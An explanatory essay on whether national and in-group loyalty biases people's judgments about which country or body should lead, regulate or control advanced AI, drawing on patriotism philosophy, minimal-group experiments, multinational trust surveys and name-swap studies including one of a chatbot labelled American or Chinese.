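# In-group and nationalist bias in judgments about who should control advanced AI

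## What is being claimed, and what would make the claim biased?

Advanced AI is artificial intelligence that can do most kinds of work at least as well as people. Some writers call it artificial general intelligence, or superintelligence if they expect it to far exceed human ability. Whoever builds it first or controls it may gain great economic and military power, so people argue about which country, bloc or company that should be. Many are confident that it should be their own, and often add that this would be best for everyone.

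People also tend to think well of the groups they belong to, and psychologists have studied this for more than fifty years. Confidence in one's own group might therefore come from good reasons, from belonging to it, or from a mixture the person cannot easily sort out. The issue predates today's AI systems. According to The Next Web's *Expert predicts 'AI nationalism' will change geopolitical landscape* (2018), the investor Ian Hogarth expected the United States and China to form a duopoly in AI, leaving other countries to choose a sponsor or band together.

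An Ohioan may think the United States should lead in advanced AI while someone from Sichuan thinks China should, even though they have read the same things and know equally much about AI and both governments. If they had grown up in each other's homes, they might well have swapped opinions. Whether that should trouble them depends on what each of them means by saying that a country "should" lead.

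### Interest, duty and the good of the world

The Ohioan might mean "I want my side to lead", which is a statement of interest. She expects to be safer or richer if her country is ahead, or she would simply enjoy it. She might mean "I owe my side my support", which is a claim of special duty, like the duty people feel towards their parents. Or she might mean "my side's lead would be better for the world", which is an impartial claim. The first two claims are partial because they concern what a person may or should prefer given whose side she is on.

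A judgment is biased, in the sense used here, when someone answers a question differently because a group is their own, though that fact is irrelevant to the question. The fact is relevant to interest and duty, because whether an American lead serves the Ohioan's interests depends on her being American, and so does any duty she has to support it. She can still get the facts wrong, perhaps by overestimating how much of the money would reach Ohio, but she favours her own side openly. Whether an American lead would be better for the world does not depend on where she grew up, so if her upbringing changes her answer, something has gone wrong in how she reached it.

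The two people can both be right about their own interests, even if those interests conflict. But if each claims that a lead by their own country would be better for the world than a lead by the other's, at least one of them is mistaken. Tolstoy made a similar complaint about patriots, that each thinks his own country is the best when only one can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Patriotism* (2009) fairly replies that a patriot can believe in her country's merits without ranking it above all others, but this doesn't help in the AI case because the claim is a ranking.

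Some philosophers defend loyalty to one's country purely as a duty. Alasdair MacIntyre argued in a 1984 lecture that patriotism is a central virtue, because people learn morality inside a particular community and depend on that community to sustain it. He accepted that patriotism might sometimes require him to support a national enterprise whose success "would not be in the best interests of mankind". Readers may find this repugnant, but MacIntyre does not present loyalty as concern for the world. Galston (2018) makes a milder case in *In defense of a reasonable patriotism*, arguing that decent politics, and democratic politics especially, can only happen within separate political communities. People therefore have a reason to care about their own community without claiming that it is better than others.

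The word "lead" is ambiguous. It can mean having the most capable AI systems or having them first. Owning AI means holding the legal title and collecting the profits. Governments regulate AI by making rules for those who build and use it. Control belongs to whoever can decide in practice what the systems do, including when to switch them off. Different parties often hold these roles. In 2018, The Next Web described a field in which American companies led while Washington had almost no AI policy, and the Chinese government, which was behind, worked closely with its largest technology firms on development. A person could consistently want American firms to lead, European officials to regulate and nobody to have sole control.

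Surveys and arguments mix up who should regulate AI, which country should be ahead, and who should own the most powerful system. Asking people which government they trust to regulate AI doesn't show which country they want to be ahead. The argument that elected governments answer to their voters, however strong it is, applies to state regulation and control. It gives much less support to the idea that a private company in the same country should own the most powerful system in the world.

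### How loyalty turns into a verdict on merit

Few people defend a national lead in AI by interest or duty alone, at least when they speak to foreigners. The philosopher Simon Keller has an account of why. Keller (2005), in *Patriotism as bad faith*, argued that patriotism pushes people towards a kind of self-deception. "Bad faith" is Jean-Paul Sartre's term for hiding unpleasant truths from oneself. The argument runs roughly like this:

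1. The patriot is loyal to her country because it is hers. If she were loyal to its virtues, she would transfer her loyalty whenever a neighbouring country turned out to have more of them, and she does not.
2. Yet when someone asks why she is loyal, she points to virtues and achievements. Keller thinks she has to. A son can love his father without thinking him an especially good man, but a patriot must endorse her country.
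3. So she has a motive to find merits in her country whether or not the evidence supports them, and she forms beliefs about it differently from the way she forms beliefs about other countries.
4. She cannot admit to this motive and remain a patriot, so she hides it from herself.

The Ohioan could reach the impartial claim by the same steps. She starts out wanting America to lead. When a Brazilian asks why he should want that too, "because I live there" doesn't answer him, so she talks about courts, a free press and elections. Asked the same question, the Sichuanese might talk about how fast China brought people out of poverty or how long it has gone without a foreign war. These considerations are all relevant and may be sound. But neither person formed their view because of them, and if one turned out to be wrong, each would probably look for another. This is what critics suspect when they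 ask whether the American preference is patriotism in disguise.

In *Against patriotism*, Keller (2009) describes his own bias when watching Geelong, his Australian football team. When the umpire gives a doubtful decision to the other side, Keller quickly concludes that it is wrong, even though the umpire is on the spot and he is far away in the stands. If he has to concede that Geelong benefited from a wrong decision, he will probably add that it was about time. He sincerely believes these judgments.

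The football example also shows why the point shouldn't be overstated. Umpires do make mistakes, so some of the Geelong supporter's complaints are correct, and a biased belief can be true. Having partisans on both sides also doesn't make the teams equally good, and nobody can work out the score from the fact that both crowds are shouting. In the same way, the Ohioan and the Sichuanese could be equally biased even if one country's lead would in fact be much better or much worse for the world than the other's.

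Keller's critics accept that patriots often deceive themselves but deny that patriotism requires it. In *Patriotism Without Bad Faith*, Callan (2011) separates love of a state from love of a people. His example is Zarah Ghahramani, an Iranian student who was jailed and tortured for political activity and still loved Iran while condemning its government. Callan argues that her love does not depend on flattering beliefs about Iran's record, because it is justified by the worth of the people and the hope that they can build something just. On the same grounds, a loyal American could think that the US government should not control advanced AI.

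Costa (2011), in *The Fragility of Patriotism*, doubts that states and peoples separate so neatly, since bad governments often have plenty of popular support. Her own objection to Keller is that some patriots do respond to evidence. As an American infantryman in the Second World War, the poet Anthony Hecht watched machine-gunners from his own side kill a group of German women and children who were coming to surrender. He then listened to his comrades make excuses all day, and lost his patriotism altogether. Costa also points out that people, including scientists, reasonably hold on to well-supported beliefs when a single awkward fact turns up. To prove bad faith, one has to show that a person repeatedly dismisses compelling evidence, almost regardless of what it is.

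This seems the right standard for arguments about AI. An American who keeps her opinion after hearing of one abuse of AI by an American agency has not shown bias. Stronger evidence of bias would be if she treated each American abuse as an aberration and each Chinese abuse as typical of the system, or if a Chinese observer did the reverse. Keller discusses this habit in an interview with Sardoč, *The trouble with patriotism*. He suspects that patriots come to see their country's crimes as outweighed by the good, justified by circumstances, or no reflection of its true nature. His claim that patriotism always involves bad faith looks too strong in light of Hecht. The weaker claim, that loyalty gives people a standing motive to misjudge their own side, is enough reason to suspect the impartial claim, but experiments are needed to show how strong that motive is.

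### Three ways the judgment could go wrong

In-group favouritism means judging the members, acts or products of one's own group more kindly because they are one's own. A person shows it if she thinks the safety promises of an AI company from her own country are sincere but would doubt the same promises from a foreign company.

An arbitrary group label can be enough to trigger in-group bias. The social psychologist Henri Tajfel wanted to know whether people would favour their own group when the groups had no quarrel and the individual had nothing to gain, and Tajfel, Billig and colleagues published the results in 1971. According to Age of the Sage's *Henri Tajfel, experiments*, the first experiment involved 64 schoolboys in Bristol, aged 14 and 15. The experimenters flashed dots on a screen and asked the boys to guess the number. They then gave the boys labels such as "overestimator" or "underestimator",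 supposedly based on their guesses but actually assigned at random. Each boy divided small sums, counted in tenths of a penny, between pairs of other boys whom he knew only by code number and group. He could give nothing to himself. The boys divided the money fairly when both recipients belonged to the same group, but a large majority favoured their own group when the recipients came from different ones.

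The second experiment had 48 boys, according to the same site's *minimal group paradigm, experiments, henri tajfel*. This time the labels were "Klee group" and "Kandinsky group", supposedly after the painter each boy preferred. The boys chose from rows of 13 paired payments, which the experimenters had designed to pull different motives apart. Suppose that in one such row the payment to the boy's own group rises from 7 to 19 in steps of one, while the payment to the other group rises from 1 to 25 in steps of two:

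| Choice | Own group | Other group | Own group's lead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 7 | 1 | +6 | 8 |
| Centre | 13 | 13 | 0 | 26 |
| Right end | 19 | 25 | −6 | 44 |

A boy who wanted the most money for his own group, or for everybody, would choose the right end. The left end gives his group 12 fewer points but puts it 6 ahead of the other group. Tajfel and Turner (1979), in *An Integrative Theory of Intergroup Conflict*, reported that across studies of this kind the size of the gap mattered more to people than their own group's profit, although fairness also had a good deal of influence. This is a concern for the debate about AI because a lead is a gap. Someone who cares about the gap for its own sake might accept a worse outcome for everyone, including her own country, as long as her country stayed ahead.

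Critics have long suspected that the set-up produces the result. Subjects who are sorted into groups and given nothing else to go on may guess that the experimenter wants them to use the groups. Tajfel and Turner answered that only a tiny minority of subjects had any idea of the hypothesis, and that these did not always act on it. They added that favouritism survived when experimenters openly assigned people to groups at random. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a recent critique of social psychology, argues that the design is a poor guide to life outside the laboratory because it strips out merit, need and past dealings, which people normally use when they divide things up. *Unequal Resource Division Occurs in the Absence of Group Division and Identity* (Deschrijver and Ramsey, 2025) goes further. If it is right, group identity may not be what drove the boys' choices.

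*Minimal Group Effect*, by Sánchez-Zavala, Corral Frías and Lucas, describes a 2025 study that found in-group favouritism in all 20 countries it covered, to varying degrees, and an earlier comparison in which Americans showed more of it than Japanese participants did. The Ohioan and the Sichuanese may therefore not be equally biased. The paper also summarises a 2017 meta-analysis in which favouritism grew when researchers primed people with loyalty or competition, or led them to see the other group as immoral, and shrank when they stressed equality. Talk of an AI race against a wicked rival involves most of the conditions that increased favouritism.

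The Bristol experiments show that people can favour their own side for no good reason, but they involved tenths of a penny and don't show that the same bias shapes views about superintelligence. The Psychological Science Accelerator's *PSA008*, a multi-country project, set out to test whether favouritism towards these meaningless groups is related to favouritism towards fellow nationals, so researchers in the field do not take the connection for granted.

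Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one wants, while believing oneself fair. The psychologist Ziva Kunda gave the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). Kunda argued that people cannot simply believe whatever they like, because they have to construct a justification that would look reasonable to a neutral observer. Their wishes influence which memories they search and which standards of proof they apply. Intelligence and knowledge therefore don't reliably protect against motivated reasoning, since a well-informed person can draw on more facts to justify the conclusion they want. An engineer at an AI company reasons this way if he checks every line of a study that finds his firm's safety work weak, but accepts a study that praises it after reading only the summary.

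Callan's article opens with the example of young American infantrymen in the Second World War, who commonly believed that their country led the world in technology and had the best tanks. Only the sharper ones noticed that German tanks outgunned theirs, and they then had to explain this away in front of the others.

A selection effect is a distortion that comes from who is in the sample or the debate, and it can arise even if every individual reasons well. If the people who apply to work at an AI company are those who already think it is the most responsible one, its staff will agree that it is, even if none of them distorted any evidence. The research on favouritism has the same weakness. Sánchez-Zavala and colleagues note that most minimal-group studies used white, middle-class university students from richer countries, so for decades psychologists knew much more about how such groups behave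 in places like Ohio than in places like Sichuan. Correcting this distortion requires including the people who were missing, because more careful thinking by each participant does not remove it.

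## Do people trust their own country most with AI?

Many publics trust their own country most with AI, though often by a small margin, and in some places people clearly trust a foreign power more. One might expect a more consistent preference, since the Bristol schoolboys favoured groups that meant nothing to them and countries mean a great deal to most people. Most pollsters have asked who should regulate AI, and fewer have asked who should build or control the most capable systems, which limits what the results can contribute to an argument about who should lead.

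### Trust to regulate AI, country by country

The broadest evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports on Pew's surveys of 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025, and of 3,605 Americans that March. Pew asked people how much they trusted the United States, China, the European Union and their own country to regulate the use of AI effectively. They could answer a lot, some, not too much, none at all or not sure. The percentages here combine "a lot" and "some".

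In the median country, the one in the middle when all 25 are lined up by their result, 55% of adults trusted their own country. The medians were 53% for the EU, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Each median can come from a different country, so the two points between "own country" and "EU" don't show how often people put their own country first. The national figures do:

| Trust to regulate AI, 2025 (%) | Own country | EU | United States | China |
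|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 89 | 44 | 64 | 27 |
| Germany | 70 | 71 | 33 | 23 |
| Hungary | 56 | 56 | 56 | 43 |
| Poland | 53 | 44 | 37 | 13 |
| Nigeria | 46 | 72 | 79 | 79 |
| United States | 44 | 43 | 44 | 13 |
| Japan | 41 | 43 | 41 | 7 |
| Greece | 22 | 38 | 37 | 34 |

People trusted their own country most in 13 of the 25 countries, and it tied for first in France, Hungary and the Netherlands. In the other nine, they trusted at least one of the three big powers more. Some of these gaps are too small to mean anything. Americans, Britons, Swedes and Brazilians put their own country ahead by one point, and Germans put theirs behind by one. People clearly preferred their own country, by six points or more, in eight countries: Australia, Canada, India, Indonesia, Mexico, Poland, South Africa and Turkey.

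India is the extreme case, with 89% of people trusting their country to regulate AI and 71% trusting it a lot. Yet 35% of Indians told Pew that they had heard or read nothing about AI, and another 19% gave no answer. Even if the other 11% of Indians, who did not say they trusted their country on AI, all came from these two groups, 43% of Indian adults trusted it to regulate a technology they had never heard of or gave no answer about. They cannot have been judging India's AI rules. Presumably they were extending a general confidence in their country, or in its government, to a new subject. Loyalty could explain this, but a sensible person who approved of a regulator's other work might answer the same way.

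Greeks were the least trusting, with 22% trusting Greece and 73% not. In Greece, Kenya and Nigeria, people trusted their own country less than any of the three outside powers (though one of these, the EU, includes Greece). The gap in Nigeria was 33 points. Face-to-face interviews may have made Indians and Indonesians more polite about their own government, but Kenyans and Nigerians were also interviewed face to face.

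Pew put the same question to 13,696 adults in 12 other countries between February and May 2026. According to Pew Research Center's *Do people trust China, the U.S. or the EU to regulate AI?* (2026), people in half of these places trusted their own country more than any of the three powers. About eight in ten Pakistanis and Bangladeshis trusted their own country, compared with about 40% at most in Peru, Chile, Colombia, and the West Bank and East Jerusalem. Across both rounds, people put their own country first in about 19 of 37 places.

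China had the highest median of the three powers in 2026, at 43%, compared with 35% for the United States and 34% for the EU. Pew surveyed a different set of countries in 2025, so the medians can't be used to judge whether trust in Chinese regulation has grown. The 2026 group consists mostly of middle-income countries, where people tend to view China more favourably than in rich ones.

### The American and Chinese publics

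The Pew surveys cannot show whether the Sichuanese woman in the earlier example is typical of her country, because neither round included China. The political scientist Xiaojun Li ran parallel surveys in the United States and China. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports that respondents in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival government least, with the EU, technology firms and research institutes in between. This matched Li's prediction, set out in the talk *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (2025), that citizens trust their own country more than others, and that the gap widens when the other country seems untrustworthy or hostile.

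Li's surveys measured trust to lead global AI governance, so they are more relevant to the dispute over leadership than Pew's are. They don't show whether respondents were making the impartial claim or only expected their own government to look after its own citizens. Some Chinese respondents may also have been reluctant to criticise their government in a survey, so the true Chinese ranking could differ from the measured one.

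A ranking also doesn't show how large the gaps in trust are. In Pew's 2025 data, Americans too trusted their own country most and China least, but the United States was only one point ahead of the EU and 31 points ahead of China. Americans were slightly more likely to distrust their own country (47%) than to trust it (44%), while slightly more trusted the EU (43%) than distrusted it (40%). On these numbers, Americans oppose China as a regulator more than they favor their own government.

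Only 8% of Americans had a lot of trust in their country, and another 37% had some (the total is 44% because of rounding). Because most of this trust was weak, the total could easily change with the wording of the question. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter of Stanford University's yearly AI Index, reports a lower American figure, 31%. That figure appears to come from a different survey, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with Pew's 44%, and the difference between the two doesn't show that trust has fallen.

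The Chinese may trust their government with AI more than Americans trust theirs partly because they like AI more. Cave's *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* describes a 2026 Gallup poll of 37 countries in which more than 90% of Chinese respondents thought AI would mostly make daily life better, while 36% of Americans thought it mostly helpful. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed in 2025, people who were more excited than worried about AI were also more likely to trust their own country to regulate it. The difference was 35 points in Greece.

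Enthusiasm for AI can't explain the order Li found, though. People in his surveys who thought AI was good for society trusted every actor more, including the rival government, and so did people with a globalist outlook. Loyalty and hostility might explain why people trust their own government most and the rival government least, but each public may also have sound reasons to fear the other's government.

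### Wanting to be ahead

Most Americans rate US leadership in AI as important when pollsters ask about it directly. In March and April 2025, RAND, an American research institute, asked a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults how important it was, on a scale from 0 to 10, that the United States be the world leader in AI development and use. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 37% chose 10, 72% chose 6 or higher, and 6% chose 0. Concern about China becoming the world leader was almost the same, with 38% at 10 and 72% at 6 or higher.

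A 10 on RAND's leadership scale meant "critical to U.S. national interest", so people who chose it were judging what is good for the United States. They may also believe that American leadership is good for Brazilians, but RAND didn't ask, and the 72% isn't evidence that Americans think so.

RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important, after controlling for sex, education and age. Familiarity made little difference to how much they worried about a Chinese lead. RAND concluded that this worry comes from people's general view of China and owes little to what they know about AI. That fits in-group bias fairly well, but it would also fit people who know little about AI and have an informed concern about China.

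The same survey described increasingly capable AI systems and asked "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents chose one of seven answers, shown in random order: a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight necessary, and none of the above. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that "none of the above" was the most popular answer. Among those who chose a real option, more than half chose one of the two kinds of partnership, ahead of both the US government and private firms.

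Many of the people who wanted America to lead evidently did not want the American government to run the most capable systems. The public seems to grasp the difference between having the best AI and controlling it better than some of the people who write about the AI race. But a nationalist could choose a public-private partnership, which might consist of the US government and three Californian companies, so the result is less internationalist than it may sound. Only the multinational option clearly involves sharing control with foreigners, and even there most respondents probably imagined the United States as a member.

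Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as expressing no opinion, but some respondents may have meant literally that they trusted nobody on the list to run such systems, which would be quite a strong view about control.

The researchers then estimated how each attitude changed the odds of picking a given option over "none of the above", while holding the other attitudes, age, income and sex fixed. From their coefficients one can work out the following:

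- Each extra point of importance that people gave to US leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 26%, and of choosing a multinational partnership by about 18%.
- Each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership raised the odds of choosing the US government by about 14% and private firms by about 11%. It had no detectable effect on the odds of choosing a multinational partnership.
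- Each extra point of importance that people gave to monitoring advanced AI raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23%, about twice as much as for the US government.

People who wanted America to lead were thus more likely to have an opinion about control, whether national or international. Fear of China was associated specifically with favoring American control. These associations come from a single survey and don't show that making people more afraid of China would change their views on who should run AI.

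Later polls suggest that leadership in AI is a lower priority for Americans than RAND's headline implies. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not at all important. Adding the "somewhat" group to the first gives 77%, close to RAND's 72%, so the two surveys agree reasonably well and the difference depends on whether that group is counted. Among Americans aged 65 and over, 56% thought US leadership was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30.

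Question wording also affects how much rivalry people report. In the summer of 2025, Verasight asked 1,509 Americans how concerned they were about "foreign nations" winning the AI race, without naming China (*A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*). Sixteen percent were extremely concerned, and 30% were not concerned at all.

Leading in AI gets even less support when pollsters ask about it alongside other aims. Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. About eight in ten US adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China. The public may feel similarly in countries that are further behind. Magyar Nemzet's *Itt a felmérés* (2026), a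 Hungarian newspaper article, reports that 53% of Canadians and Britons would accept their country falling behind in the technology race if that guaranteed safety. This result depends heavily on the guarantee, which nobody can offer.

Polling on what the Chinese public thinks about leading in AI is scarcer. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, an American think tank, surveyed people in both countries in 2025, running the Chinese survey jointly with the Carter Center. *Chinese Public Values Global Leadership More than Americans Do* reports that the Chinese public was keener than the American public on leading the world. The surveys concerned leadership in general, so they can only suggest how Chinese respondents would have answered about AI.

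### Where the own-side explanation falls short

The simplest explanation is that people rate their own side higher because they like it. This predicts the Indian result and Li's result, but much of the rest is hard to explain this way.

Few Americans think their country is ahead in AI, contrary to what this account would lead us to expect. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI and only 12% thought the United States was, while 18% called them equal and 33% were unsure. People in many other countries also put China ahead, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*. Whether or not these Americans are right, their answers are evidence against boastfulness more than against loyalty, since believing that a rival is ahead can strengthen the wish to catch up.

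Low trust in one's own country doesn't rule out favouritism. Greeks who distrust Greece to regulate AI might still trust it more than foreigners would, but Pew asked nobody outside Greece about Greek regulation. Pew did ask people in 24 other countries about the United States, and a median of 36% trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 44% of Americans. But in eight of those countries, including India, Israel, Kenya and South Korea, people trusted the United States to regulate AI more than Americans did.

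People in EU countries can see either their country or the EU as their own group, and they differ in which they trust more with AI. In the Netherlands, 68% trusted each. Poles trusted Poland more than the EU by nine points, while Italians trusted the EU more than Italy by five, Spaniards by six and Greeks by 16. Trust in the EU ranged from 38% in Greece to 71% in Germany. The median across the nine member countries that Pew surveyed was 54%, only a little higher than the 48% median outside the EU, and Nigerians, at 72%, trusted the EU at least as much as people in any member country did. The small gap between members and outsiders suggests that shared membership is not the main reason for these answers.

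Within countries, trust varied widely with people's political views. In Poland, 61% of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavourable view. In Germany, 43% of people who liked the far-right party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of those who didn't. In Spain, 45% of people on the right trusted the United States on AI, compared with 21% of those on the left.

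Trust also varies with support for the party in power. In March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to the White House, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted the United States to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. In most of the countries surveyed, supporters of the governing party were more trusting. Americans asked whether they trust "the United States" may therefore be thinking of the country, the constitution or the current president. If Republican trust fell and Democratic trust rose under a Democratic president, that would strongly suggest that people were loyal mostly to their party. Figures from a single month can't show this, because Republicans may simply prefer the policies that a Republican government adopts.

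The surveys rule out the simple idea that everyone rates their own country highest, but in-group favouritism may still exist. A person can favour her party, her country and her continent at once, and she can be hostile to a rival while having a low opinion of her own government.

### Why trusting one's own government can be reasonable

Where people do trust their own country most, they may have good reasons, and the reasons have nothing to do with flattery.

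Regulation is mostly local. If an AI system wrongly refuses a Canadian a mortgage, a Canadian regulator has the power and the duty to help her, and Chinese officials have neither. Her own government also shares more of her interests, because it suffers politically when Canadians come to harm. She can therefore trust Ottawa to regulate AI more than she trusts Beijing or Washington without thinking that Canadians are better people. A Chinese citizen can reason the same way about Beijing, and both can be right because each is judging which government serves their own interests.

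She probably knows more about her own country as well. She reads its newspapers and has dealt with its offices, but may know little about the EU. The surveys support this in some countries. In Japan, 37% were unsure whether to trust the EU and 21% were unsure about Japan, and there was a similar gap in Argentina. But the median share who were unsure was nearly the same for people's own country (12%), the EU (15%), the United States (11%) and China (13%). It seems unlikely that people know as much about the great powers as about home, so they are probably willing to judge the great powers on less knowledge. If so, their distrust of foreigners may rest on less evidence than they realise.

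Citizens of a democracy can also vote out their own government but not a foreign one, which is a real reason to trust their own more with power over them. This doesn't explain the whole pattern, since Chinese respondents also put their own government first, though they have no national elections that could remove it. The Democrats whom Pew surveyed in March 2025 could vote, but their party had just lost. Their lower trust is what one would expect from people who judge accountability by election results as well as by the right to vote.

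These reasons weaken the surveys as evidence of bias, because even a fair-minded public would tend to trust its own government most to regulate AI at home. But they don't support the impartial claim that the whole world should trust that government most. An American has a reason to trust the US government because she can vote in its elections. A Kenyan can't vote in them, so if Kenyans trust the United States on AI (62% did), it must be for other reasons.

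A survey could get closer to the impartial claim by asking everyone about the same beneficiaries. Pollsters might ask both Americans and Chinese which government they would trust to make AI rules for people in Brazil, where neither group has a vote or a personal stake. But the United States and China have different records, so people who rate them differently may be responding to those records rather than to their feelings about the governments. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the conduct the same and change only the name of the country.

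## Does the same act look worse under a rival's name?

In a name-swap test, researchers present the same act, proposal or argument under different names and compare the verdicts. Psychologists were running these tests with the names of countries long before anyone argued about who should control AI. Suppose researchers describe a government's offer to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. They tell a random half of their American subjects that the offer comes from Washington, and the other half that it comes from Beijing. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, including in what they think of both governments. If the first half calls the offer generous and the second half calls it a trick, the terms can't be the reason, because everyone read the same terms.

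Unlike a survey about trust, the test keeps the conduct the same. It doesn't show why the name makes a difference, which is the subject of most of the disagreement about these experiments.

### Cold War double standards

The psychologist Stuart Oskamp ran some of the earliest tests in the 1960s. In a study he published in 1965, American university students applied a double standard to similar or identical actions by the United States and the Soviet Union.

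Oskamp and Hartry (1968), in *A factor-analytic study of the double standard in attitudes*, asked 320 college freshmen about 50 actions that the United States and Russia had both recently taken. The freshmen almost always rated the American actions favourably and usually rated the same Russian actions unfavourably. The double standard was most extreme for warlike and competitive acts, fairly small for conciliatory ones, and almost absent for acts that involved the free spread of information.

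Some of this difference could be self-interest. A Soviet weapons programme threatened American students and an American one did not, so a student who disliked only the Soviet programme may have been judging it by her own safety. But the difference is harder to defend if the students thought they were rating the acts on their merits. If the same pattern holds for AI, Americans and Chinese should disagree most about acts such as building military AI or racing to train a larger model, and least about those such as publishing safety research.

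Oskamp and Hartry also ran a factor analysis, which groups items that people tend to rate alike. Warlike acts formed a similar cluster for both countries, so the students apparently saw a hostile act as hostile whoever committed it. The three smaller clusters hardly overlapped between the two countries. A student might have seen a visiting orchestra as friendly if it came from Chicago and as propaganda if it came from Moscow. She would then have been rating what she saw as two different acts, even though the questionnaire described them identically, which makes it harder to say that she rated the same act differently.

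When Oskamp and Hartry gave students information from both sides, the students' attitudes became more neutral, and they judged American warlike acts in particular less favorably. Some of the double standard therefore came from having heard only one side, which people can correct without becoming less loyal.

In *U.S. and Canadian Attitudes Toward International Interactions*, published more than two decades later, Eagles and Tobin (1992) gave parallel questionnaires to American and French-Canadian university students. They reused Oskamp's statements that still applied and added newer ones. Both groups showed a double standard, and it was stronger among the Americans. Gender, education and party generally made little difference.

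Loyalty to one's own country does not easily explain the Canadian result, since the United States is not the Canadians' country. They may have favoured an ally, relied on much the same news as Americans, or had good reasons to think that American actions were more benign. In-group favouritism is a more plausible explanation for the extra bias among the Americans, although the two groups of students could differ in many other ways. A group of Soviet students would have helped a great deal, because if American conduct really was better, they should have rated it higher too, at least after allowing for their own loyalties.

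### Dangerous cars and peace plans

The most quoted name-swap result concerns a car. The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West told one group of Americans that a particular German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the US government was considering restricting it. They told another group the same about the Ford Explorer, an American car, with the German government considering the restriction. Stanovich gives the results in Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*:

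| Americans in favour of a ban (%) | German car in the US | Ford Explorer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales | 78.4 | 51.4 |
| Ban from the streets | 73.7 | 39.2 |

Stanovich treats the gap as myside bias, evaluating evidence and arguments from the standpoint of one's existing side or opinion. He also says the bias does not depend on measured intelligence, which matters for whether experts are less prone to it.

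The experiment changed more than the nationality of the car, though. It named the Ford Explorer but not the German car. Many Americans would have known that the Explorer was legal at home and might have inferred that its record was tolerable, but they knew nothing about the German car except that it killed people. The people at risk and the government imposing the ban also changed, from American to German. An American might favour a ban at home because she cares more about people near her, or hesitate to support a ban in Germany because she thinks Germans should decide which cars are allowed on their streets.

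Caring less about German deaths is a bias if the question is whether a dangerous car should be on the road, and respecting Germany's right to decide doesn't require opposing its ban. A cleaner experiment would leave both cars unnamed and vary the car's nationality separately from the country considering the ban. With four groups instead of two, researchers could tell how much of the 27-point gap in support for a sales ban came from wanting to protect an American product and how much from wanting to protect American lives.

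Experiments on peace proposals come closer to the questions people face over AI, because they concern an agreement with an adversary. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of a proposal because the other side made it. *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002) reports that Israeli Jews rated a real peace plan written by Israelis less favourably when told it came from the Palestinians than when told it came from the Israeli government. In a second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both devalued a Palestinian plan when they believed it came from the other side.

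The second study also shows that people don't always count their own government as their own side. Jewish hawks, who opposed concessions, thought a proposal attributed to the dovish Israeli government was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries. Israeli Arabs also saw it as bad for their people, but Jewish doves did not share the hawks' view. As with Pew's question about trusting the United States, Americans' judgments of "the American proposal" in an experiment may reflect how they feel about the president.

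Judgments of a proposal can shift even when the proposer stays the same. In a related experiment, *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction*, Israeli Jews read about a concession that Israel had proposed and were told that the other side had either accepted or rejected it. Their evaluation of the concession depended on which response they read about. This may have been sensible reasoning, since an opponent who has studied an offer and likes it might have noticed something the reader missed.

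In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who proposes them. This could easily happen with an AI treaty. If a draft bans "military use of frontier systems except for defence", an American may assume that an American drafter means missile interceptors and that a Chinese drafter means something more sinister. Two people could then disagree about the treaty without realizing that they interpret its terms differently.

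### One chatbot under two flags

Experiments on AI itself are recent, and their results are less dramatic than those of the Cold War experiments. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, recruited 403 American adults who resembled the country in age, sex and ethnicity but had more degrees. The researchers introduced half of them to "DiscoveryAI", supposedly from a new American company, and half to "ZhengheAI", supposedly from a new Chinese one. All the participants actually talked to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

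Each participant first rated one of two statements from 0 to 100, either that government surveillance is sometimes necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid. The chatbot then argued against the participant's position over three rounds. The researchers excluded 40 people who failed checks on what they had seen, including the chatbot's name and nationality, so the remaining participants knew which country's AI they were supposedly talking to.

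The chatbot persuaded people under both labels. On a scale where higher scores were closer to the chatbot's position, the average rose from 25 to 36. Liu and colleagues had predicted that Americans would resist the chatbot when it was labeled Chinese, but the label made no detectable difference. The data ruled out a difference as large as 0.28 standard deviations, the smallest the study could reliably detect, but only narrowly, so a somewhat smaller effect on persuasion remains possible. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages insulted the AI or its origin, and these were split about evenly between the two labels.

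The label did affect one kind of trust, measured before the conversation began. Participants had more "human-like trust" in the American chatbot, meaning they were more inclined to think it honest and concerned for people's well-being. The gap was 0.26 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with the American chatbot would have higher trust than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. Participants trusted the two chatbots almost equally to work well.

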